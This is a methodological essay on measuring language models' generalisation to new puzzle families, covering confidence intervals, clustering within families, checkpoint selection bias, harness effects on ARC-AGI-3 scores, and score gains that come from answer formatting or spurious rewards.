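On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed its 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, and luck in choosing among entries can't explain a rise of 67 points.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open Qwen model, four graphics processors and twelve hours of computing. Several copies of the model separately write programs that turn one grid into another. They test these programs on the puzzle's solved examples, because a program that gets those wrong can't be the right rule. A further step inspects the copies' solutions and revises the answers.

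Since the private puzzles were hidden and the systems ran offline, the winning results are strong evidence that these systems can solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they have never seen. They are weaker evidence of transfer to a new kind of puzzle, because every team had about 1,000 public examples in the same format and years of published work on how to solve them. The private set is close to an in-distribution test for a system built with those examples. A small network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which suggests that a system can solve a fair share of these puzzles through specialised training alone.

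Secrecy and novelty are separate choices, and an evaluator who wants both has to keep a whole puzzle family secret. Most studies need more than one source of puzzles. Generated puzzles suit controlled comparisons, where the evaluator changes one thing at a time. A public collection can show whether the result depends on the generator, provided that the evaluator checks the collection against the training data and scores the original model too. A secret set is best saved for the final versions of the model, because it becomes less useful each time it is used.

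| | Generated | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact puzzles in training data | Unlikely if new and checked for duplicates | Possible, and hard to rule out | Unlikely unless an earlier test exposed them |
| Supply | Very large for most families | Fixed | Fixed, and less useful after each test |
| Difficulty | The evaluator sets it | Often uneven | The organisers can match it using people's results |
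| Typical faults | Shared patterns, faulty verifiers | Wrong or incomplete answer keys | Similar faults, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Comparison with other models | Needs new test runs | Easy if the limits match | Depends on the organisers |
| Copyright | Rarely a problem | Depends on each author's licence | Less pressing, since nobody republishes the puzzles |

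## How many puzzles, and from how many families, does a test need?

A test uses only a sample of the puzzles it could have used, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Many of the tests described so far have about 50 puzzles, so luck can affect their scores a lot. Adding puzzles reduces this effect, but for a claim about new puzzle families in general, the number of families soon matters more than the number of puzzles.

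### The margin around one score

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 puzzles, or 60%. The *standard error* measures how much a score like this typically varies from one random set of puzzles to another. For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n is the number of puzzles. Here it gives √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The usual 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 46% to 74%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh puzzles and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true accuracy.

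The formula fails when a model solves few or no puzzles. With 0 of 50 correct, p is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This would imply that the model can never solve such a puzzle, which 50 failures can't prove. With one, two or three correct answers, the interval extends below zero.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true accuracy instead of from the score. For a score of zero, the highest accuracy that qualifies satisfies p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to

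p = 3.84/(n + 3.84).

If a model solves none of 50 puzzles, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 7.1%. This is reasonable, because a model with a true accuracy of 7.1% would fail all 50 about 2.5% of the time. If the model solves none of 500 puzzles, the upper end is 0.8%.

In the games experiment in *REASONING GYM*, the score on a held-out family rose from 0.0% to 3.3% over three runs of the same 50 problems. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that training can "bootstrap entirely new reasoning capabilities". But a model that could already solve 3.3% of such problems would score zero on a set of 50 about 18% of the time, so a single run at zero doesn't show that the ability was absent.

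The other two runs add some evidence, but how much depends on which problems the trained model solved, and the paper doesn't report this. If its five correct answers were to five different problems, and training had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all five came after training rather than before it. If it solved the same two problems repeatedly, we would learn little about the rest of the family. The improvement may well be real, but this is weak evidence for a claim about new capabilities.

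Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the usual interval performs on small tests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the 1.96 rule for large samples.) They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

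Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, also did poorly. The Wilson interval did well, as did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For a score of 0 out of 50, the Bayesian interval ends at 7.0%, almost the same place as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

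The simulations slightly favour the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. The researchers also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval generally did at least as well as the usual one. A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is tolerable on its own, but the failures near 0% matter more here because scores on held-out families are often close to zero.

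### The margin of a gap

Both scores in a generalisation gap are uncertain. Suppose a model solves 40 of 50 in-distribution (ID) puzzles and 30 of 50 out-of-distribution (OOD) puzzles. The gap is 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 8.9 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 17.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 37.5 points. The model probably does worse on the OOD puzzles, but the evaluator can't tell whether the loss is trivial or severe.

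Checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap is the wrong way to judge a gap. Here the Wilson intervals overlap (67% to 89% for the ID score and 46% to 72% for the OOD score), but the interval for the gap excludes zero. For the true gap to be zero, both scores would have to be wrong by a lot, in opposite directions.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of puzzles, so halving it takes four times as many. With 200 puzzles in each set, it would be 8.8 points. An evaluator can also work out in advance how many puzzles a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ between true accuracies p₁ and p₂, each set needs about

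n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/δ²

puzzles. For accuracies of 80% and 60%, this gives about 80 puzzles per set. With only 50 per set, the test would miss this 20-point gap about four times in ten. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, each set needs about 290 puzzles.

### Two models on the same puzzles

The ID and OOD sets contain different puzzles, so bad luck with one set doesn't cancel bad luck with the other. An evaluator who compares two models, or one model before and after training, can do better by giving both the same puzzles. A set that happens to be hard then lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. In symbols,

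Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two scores and the covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same puzzles hard.

For example, suppose a model solves 20 of 50 puzzles before training and 30 after it. If the two tests used different puzzles, the margin on the 20-point gain is 19.2 points. Now suppose the tests used the same puzzles, and after training the model solves 12 it had failed and fails 2 it had solved. The other 36 results don't change. The variance of the change per puzzle is 14/50 − 0.2² = 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.24/50) = 6.9 points and the margin is 13.6. Evaluators can use the same method for tests with changed wording, because each reworded puzzle has an original to compare it with.

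Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison wherever possible because it requires no extra resources. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, estimated the benefit for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. In the median case, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same difference.

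Miller also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969. The example contains an arithmetic error, and its assumptions should give about 730. However, it also assumes that a model's result on a question never varies between attempts. Reasoning models' results do vary, and with Miller's own figures for that variation and one attempt per question, the number rises to about 3,600. Most of the tests described so far are therefore too small to detect differences of a few points between puzzle-trained models.

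### More puzzles or more attempts?

If a model's answers vary, an evaluator might try each puzzle several times. This reduces the luck in the model's answers but not the luck in the choice of puzzles. Miller separates the two. If x is the model's chance of solving a given puzzle and the model makes K attempts at each of n puzzles, the variance of the score is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K)/n,

where E means the average over puzzles. Only the second term shrinks as K grows.

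In Miller's example, the puzzles range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes Var(x) = 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) equal to 1/6. An evaluator with time for 150 attempts could then choose among these designs:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 150 puzzles, 1 attempt each | 4.1 points |
| 50 puzzles, 3 attempts each | 5.3 points |
| 10 puzzles, 15 attempts each | 9.7 points |

Three attempts at each of 50 puzzles give about as much precision as single attempts at 90 puzzles. Even unlimited attempts at the 50 would give no more precision than single attempts at 150 puzzles. An evaluator who treats 150 attempts at 50 puzzles as 150 independent results will therefore report too small a margin of error. The right method is to average the attempts at each puzzle, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

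Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of model calls on new questions first. Part of the second plan's advantage came from trying several prompt wordings once every question had been used.

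Repeated attempts are more useful in paired comparisons. Two versions of a model tend to find the same puzzles hard, so pairing cancels much of the luck in the choice of puzzles. The luck in each model's answers remains, and averaging repeated attempts reduces it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference that an unpaired test with one attempt per problem can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

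With a generator, testing a model on a new puzzle usually takes no more effort than having it retry an old one, and it reduces the effect of luck in both which puzzles are chosen and how the model answers them. Repeated attempts make the most sense for a fixed collection, such as the 120 private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### Puzzles from the same family

All these formulas assume that a model's results on different puzzles are independent, but results on puzzles from the same family tend to be correlated. A model that has never learned to track a grid will probably fail most of the Sudokus in a test, so the tenth Sudoku adds much less information than the first.

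The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of variation in results that lies between families. If r is 0, knowing a puzzle's family doesn't help predict the result. If r is 1, the model solves either all of a family's puzzles or none of them.

Suppose a test has F families with V puzzles each, and the result on each puzzle has variance σ². Any two results from the same family have covariance rσ². The total for one family is a sum of V results, so its variance includes V variances and V(V − 1) covariances:

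Vσ² + V(V − 1)rσ² = Vσ²(1 + (V − 1)r).

The families are independent, so the variance of the grand total is F times this. Dividing by the square of the number of puzzles, n = FV, gives the variance of the average score:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (V − 1)r).

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent puzzles. The rest, 1 + (V − 1)r, is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent puzzles that would give an equally precise estimate.

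Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a collection that fills in templates with different names and numbers to make school maths problems. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, kept the mix of difficulty the same, and changed only the number of templates. The model was a small one trained for mathematics, and it attempted each problem 16 times. The table shows how much its average score varied between sets:

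| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points |

The intraclass correlation was about 0.74. With 10 problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more problems from the same templates would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 10/0.74, or about 13.5, independent problems. On the 10-template sets, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time.

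However, the formula underestimates the contrast in the table. It predicts that the score varies √7.66, or 2.8, times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.5. GSM-Symbolic has only 250 templates, so different sets of 100 share many of them and their scores vary less than they would with an unlimited supply. When Qiu corrected for this, the prediction nearly matched the measured ratio. An evaluator who draws a large share of the available families needs to make the same correction.

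Qiu's study also had a leak between its data splits. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation on one group of templates and tested the prediction on another, but the 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, each with two or three versions of different difficulty. The first split separated the templates within each difficulty level, so the same question could be in one group as an easy template and in the other as a hard one. Of the roughly 35 questions in the first group, between 28 and 37 were also in the second, depending on the split.

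Qiu then split the data by original question, which removed the overlap. The prediction for average accuracy barely changed. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the estimated correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Part of that fall may be because the new first group had only 15 questions.

A GSM-Symbolic template is much narrower than a puzzle family. All its problems have the same story and need the same steps, whereas two knights-and-knaves puzzles can require different deductions. The correlation within a family is therefore probably lower than 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.035 between tasks from the same project.

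The results in *REASONING GYM* give a rough estimate of r for puzzle families. The paper tests transfer within a category on five held-out families, one from each of five categories. Before training, the model's scores on these families ranged from 0.0% to 89.7%. The variance between the scores is about 0.13, and the average variance within a family, p(1 − p), is also about 0.13, so r is about 0.5. Five families are too few for a reliable estimate, and r would be lower for families that resemble each other.

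Comparisons between correlations need care when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Qiu's 0.74 is for averages over 16 attempts. Single attempts would give a lower correlation because luck in the answers adds variation within each template, but that lower correlation wouldn't mean the score was more precise.

Ignoring the grouping can also change which differences seem real. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, with the model ranked just below it. When Kotawala treated the questions as independent, the test was too small to reliably detect 4 of the 9 differences. After Kotawala allowed for the 14 subjects the questions come from, it was too small to reliably detect 6.

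### Claims about new families in general

A score on held-out families can support the claim that the model does well on those particular families, or the broader claim that it does well on new families in general. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for test questions, calling accuracy on the questions in the test *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the evaluator might have drawn other questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

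For example, *RLVE* uses 50 problems from each of its 50 held-out families, or 2,500 in total. Suppose a model solves half of them and r is 0.5. The score estimates average accuracy on those 50 families with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. If we use it to estimate accuracy on families in general, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 2,500 problems are equivalent to about 98 independent ones and the margin grows to 9.9 points. A million problems from the same 50 families would only reduce it to 9.8.

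The wider claim also depends on how the researchers chose the families. *RLVE* chose its 50 at random from a suite of 400, so its results can support a claim about the rest of the suite. The calculation would lack that justification if the 50 had been picked by hand. Even a random choice can't support a claim about kinds of families the suite leaves out.

With only one held-out family, an evaluator can't calculate a margin for families in general, because differences between families can't be estimated from just one. With a few families, the evaluator can treat each family's average as a single result, but has to replace 1.96 with a larger number because the estimate of how much families vary is poor. The replacement is 12.7 for two families, 2.8 for five, 2.3 for ten and 2.1 for twenty.

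In *REASONING GYM*, for instance, the gains on the five held-out families average 6.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the margin is 2.8 × 3.8/√5, or about 4.7 points. The interval, 1.4 to 10.9, excludes zero, so the five results together are better evidence of transfer than the games result alone. But each gain comes from a separately trained model, and the researchers don't say that they chose the families at random.

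Gains can also vary less between families than scores do, because a family's difficulty affects its scores both before and after training. A test with too few families to measure accuracy on new families in general may therefore still detect an average improvement. This isn't guaranteed, since training can raise scores on some families and lower them on others, as it did in *MindTopo*.

An evaluator with only a few families can estimate r from other data, such as earlier models' results on a wider range of families. Qiu recommends estimating it from at least 15 templates or other sources, then widening the usual interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, this raised the share of intervals containing the true average accuracy to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself reached only 85% when the test had 10 templates. However,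 an estimate of r from one model may not suit another, because models differ in which families they do badly on.

### Choosing the best version on the test set

None of these margins account for an evaluator testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Training usually produces many *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages. If several checkpoints are equally good, chance determines which one scores highest, as with the ARC contest entries.

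On average, the best of ten independent scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the best of forty is 2.16 above it. With 50 puzzles and a true accuracy of 60%, the best of ten would therefore score about 71%. Checkpoints from one training run usually solve many of the same puzzles, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected bias is

1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ),

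or 7.5 points for ρ = 0.5 and 3.4 points for ρ = 0.9. The best OOD score among 40 saved versions, which Shakhvalieva and colleagues reported, has this kind of bias.

Developers can do the same with whole models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before a release and published the best. They calculate that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated their scores are. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were.

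Models' overall scores can be less correlated than their answers to individual questions. In one group of related models that Yang and Chen studied, the correlation was 0.90 for individual answers but only 0.46 for overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to a set of 14,042 MMLU questions and a set of 1,319 maths problems. The smaller maths set gave a less precise score, so it produced 91% of the random variation in the overall score, and the models agreed less on it. The same problem can arise in a test that gives puzzle families equal weight but has far fewer puzzles in some of them.

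The simplest protection is to choose the checkpoint with one set of puzzles and report its score on another. For a claim about new families, the two sets should also use different families. Otherwise, the evaluator may pick a checkpoint that happens to do well on the test families, and testing it on fresh puzzles from those families won't reveal the bias.

Making the test set larger reduces the bias, but it doesn't stop scores from varying between checkpoints if the model is changing. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), some tests gained little from more than about 1,000 questions. The largest test, with 33,000 questions that language models had helped to write, had the most variation between checkpoints. Using 300 questions from a much smaller science test gave steadier scores than using all 33,000.

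Averaging several neighbouring checkpoints is often better than picking one. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, using the same 500 tasks for both. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

### Dividing 500 puzzles among families

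Suppose an evaluator can afford to test a model on 500 puzzles, with one attempt at each. If all 500 go to held-out families, the margin for families in general depends on how many families there are. The table assumes an accuracy of 50%, which gives the widest margins, and compares a low correlation with the rough estimate from *REASONING GYM*:

| Families × puzzles from each | Margin if r = 0.05 | Margin if r = 0.5 |
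|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 10.7 points | 31.1 points |
| 10 × 50 | 8.1 points | 22.1 points |
| 25 × 20 | 6.1 points | 14.2 points |
| 50 × 10 | 5.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 × 5 | 4.8 points | 7.6 points |

More families are better in both columns, but each one needs a generator, a verifier and someone to read its puzzles. Having few puzzles per family also makes the results for single families almost useless. If a model solves 5 of a family's 10 puzzles, the 95% Wilson interval for its solve rate on that family runs from 24% to 76%.

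The evaluator also needs some of the 500 puzzles for the ID test and for choosing a checkpoint. For a model trained on 20 families, a reasonable plan is:

| Purpose | Families | Puzzles from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | 10 held-out families | 10 | 100 |
| ID test | All 20 training families | 5 | 100 |
| OOD test | 30 other held-out families | 10 | 300 |

The ID test covers every training family, so its margin doesn't have to allow for the choice of families. With r = 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%, that margin is about 7 points. The 300 OOD puzzles have a design effect of 5.5, so they are equivalent to about 55 independent puzzles and give a margin of about 13 points. The margin for the gap between the two accuracies is √(7² + 13²), or about 15 points, so a gap of 20 points would be distinguishable from zero but a gap of 10 would not.

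The same plan is better at detecting an improvement. Suppose the evaluator also gives the original model the 300 OOD puzzles, and training changes the result on a quarter of them, for an average gain of 10 points. The variance of the change is 0.25 − 0.1² = 0.24. If the correlation between changes in the same family is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 1.9/300), or about 7.6 points, so the 10-point gain would be distinguishable from zero. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that the evaluator can check against the results.

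Every family should have a similar mix of easy and hard puzzles. If one family's puzzles are all large and another's are all small, part of the difference between the families will come from size, and r will be too high. Close relatives, such as Sudoku and Latin squares, should count as one family in these calculations, because a model that fails one will probably fail the other.

If the evaluator can build only ten held-out families for the OOD test, with 30 puzzles each, the margin of error for families in general rises to about 22 points, though the average over those ten is still accurate to about 4 points. It's then better to name the ten families, report each one's score with its Wilson interval, and claim only that the model does well or badly on them.

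## When does a change in score show generalisation or its absence?

A gap wider than its margin of error is probably real, but poor generalisation may not be the cause. The out-of-distribution (OOD) puzzles may be harder, need an unfamiliar kind of answer, or have unclear rules. The model may run out of tokens before it finishes. Its *harness*, the software that sets its prompt, memory, tools and limits, may discard something the model has already worked out. Similarly, a gain after training may not show generalisation. The training may have taught the model where to write its answer, drawn out an ability it already had, or helped it recall test problems from pretraining.

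Running out of tokens is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a model solves 30% of an OOD set and hits its token limit on another 40%. Without a limit, it would score between 30% and 70%. The evaluator should rerun the unfinished attempts with a higher limit rather than drop them from the score, because models tend to run out of tokens on the hardest puzzles.

### Two settings that tripled a score

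The best evidence on harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. There are 25 public games, and 110 more that the organisers keep secret or nearly so. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, gives the scoring rule. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level but needed twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, so a low score can mean slow play instead of failure.

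When ARC-AGI-3 came out in early 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled its developers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

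OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model and the games were the same in both tests, so the 25-point rise came from the settings rather than from a change in what the model had learned in training.

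In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison on the semi-private games with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarising the history.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
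| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who saw only the middle column might conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to learn an unfamiliar game. In the right-hand column, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. (ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so luck may have contributed to the odd result that low effort did worse than none.)

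With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is a large improvement. Many news reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores come from different harnesses.

NVIDIA's result is harder to interpret because more things changed at once. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for the model. In August, NVIDIA combined the same model with AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The combination completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

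The 70-point difference doesn't measure what AVO added, as NVIDIA says, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the test set-up also differed. The two scores also come from different games. A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence, since ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA also took parts of its interface from *VISTA* (2026), a harness that had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5. The result shows that Opus 5 can finish these games with the right software around it, so its 30.2% score was not the limit of what it could do.

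### The argument over a standard harness

ARC Prize gives every model the same simple harness so that it can compare companies' models under equal conditions. It also thinks that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need software prepared for the task, and that a score achieved with such software partly measures the cleverness of the people who wrote it.

*ARC-AGI-3* provides some evidence for this last point. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper concludes that the model could read the grid and send its moves, but that the strategies in the harness did not carry over to unseen games.

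This is a good argument against harnesses with built-in strategies, but it doesn't justify discarding a model's earlier reasoning, because retaining that reasoning isn't a strategy specific to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it tests them in conditions they rarely encounter. The same simple harness can also handicap one company's model more than another's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

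ARC Prize's own principles arguably support OpenAI's position here. Its testing policy is meant to put people and models through the same procedure, and the human players remembered their plans from one move to the next.

Company-specific features are a problem mainly because outsiders can't see how they work. If two models use different ones, an evaluator can't tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from memory management. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, called this "a potential parity issue" in his reply to OpenAI, but said he could accept it if the settings and costs were clearly reported. He would allow general settings that every customer can use and forbid harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, which seems the best solution.

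The evaluator should use the same harness for the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, and for the model before and after training. Even then, the harness may affect scores on only one of the two sets. For example, if each ID puzzle takes a single reply and each OOD puzzle takes a hundred moves, a harness that discards reasoning between moves will lower only the OOD score, creating a gap that the evaluator could mistake for a failure to generalise.

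### Matched difficulty and human baselines

To rule out harder puzzles as the cause of a gap in scores, the evaluator needs ID and OOD puzzles of similar difficulty. The number of solver steps is a rough guide to difficulty, with the same problems as for larger puzzles. A more direct method is to train a second copy of the model on the OOD kind of puzzle, using the same method and amount of practice. Suppose the original model scores 85% on the ID set and 45% on the OOD set. If the second copy also scores only about 45% on new OOD puzzles, they are hard for this model even with practice, and the 40-point gap is weak evidence about generalisation. If the copy scores 85%, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. This method requires another training run, but it measures difficulty for the model itself rather than for a solver program.

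Even experienced test designers cannot reliably judge difficulty by other means. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report says the public games are easier than the hidden ones for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which fits the technical report better.

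The uncertainty matters because ARC Prize compares scores on the two sets to detect overfitting. On ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are closely matched, it accepts a new open-source result only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. On ARC-AGI-3 it allows a gap of up to 15 points, so a system that gained 12 points on the public games through tuning could pass.

Human results help show whether a puzzle is fair. ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3, and ten of them played each game for the first time and without instructions. *VISTA* reports a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So if a model fails one of these games, the cause can't be an impossible level or rules that nobody could work out.

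"Humans can solve 100%" of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that most people would find them easy. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among the players who finished that level, so those who gave up don't affect it. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. That is a better result than beating the typical participant, because people who finish a level are probably better players than those who don't.

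To interpret a generalisation gap, the evaluator needs human scores on both sets. If people new to both kinds of puzzle solve 70% of the ID set and 68% of the OOD set, a general difference in difficulty doesn't explain a model's 40-point gap. The OOD puzzles could still be harder for language models in particular, for instance because a person sees a picture and the model gets a long list of numbers. Human scores on familiar puzzles such as Sudoku also partly reflect practice, since few adults are new to them.

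The human and the model should also have the same aids. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for the games. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Gains from a change of answer format

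A model can score higher on an unfamiliar test because it has started to write its answers in the place the marking program reads. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how often this happens, using published models and versions of them that other researchers had trained, mostly on mathematics, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

One example is a question about Anna's average speed from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The right answer is option B. The original model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put a B inside a box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. A marking program that accepts only boxed answers counted the original model's reply as wrong. Over 500 questions, accuracy measured with this program was 30.6 points higher after training. When Lyu marked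 the same replies with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text, the gain was 9.8 points.

Lyu did this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using marking programs from public code. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82% of the original gain was a change of format. To check the new marking program, Lyu had language models read a sample of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the right answer was. By their reading, the share was 77%. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

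On mathematics problems like those in training, the original models already boxed nearly all their answers, and there was almost no gain from format when the marking program read only boxed answers. A change of format can therefore raise the score on an unfamiliar test without changing the ID score, so the gain is easy to mistake for transfer.

These figures probably overstate the problem for published results. Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the marking programs on tests they weren't designed for. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained with a different recipe, showed almost no format gain.

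This kind of re-marking, called relaxed parsing, is one of the easiest controls to run because it needs only the stored replies. It rules out the possibility that the model gave the same answers before training but in a place the program didn't check. The program must apply the same rules to both models and count an unreadable reply as wrong. Lyu notes that a program allowed to skip replies could raise accuracy by skipping the hard questions. The program must also accept only a final answer. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, a model may write "suppose Zoey is a knave" and later reject it, and a program that searched for any mention of the right role would mark the reply correct.

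Format may also have affected the transfer results in *REASONING GYM*. During training, Stojanovski and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the proper format, and they attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to the format. Their results tables count only correct answers, but learning the format could raise those scores too, because the scoring program has to find an answer before it can mark it correct.

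They argue that the gains are real because arithmetic scores, which were already high, improved little at first. To score well in arithmetic, the model must already have been writing answers that the verifier could read. This is weaker evidence for geometry, where the model started near zero, because a model that knew some geometry but wrote its answers in the wrong form would also score near zero. Re-marking the original replies for correctness, regardless of their form, would show whether this happened.

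### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Relaxed parsing can't detect an ability that training merely brought out. The most surprising evidence that this happens comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning but replaced the usual reward with others that had little or nothing to do with being right. These are the gains on MATH-500, the set of 500 mathematics problems:

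| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| The right layout, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

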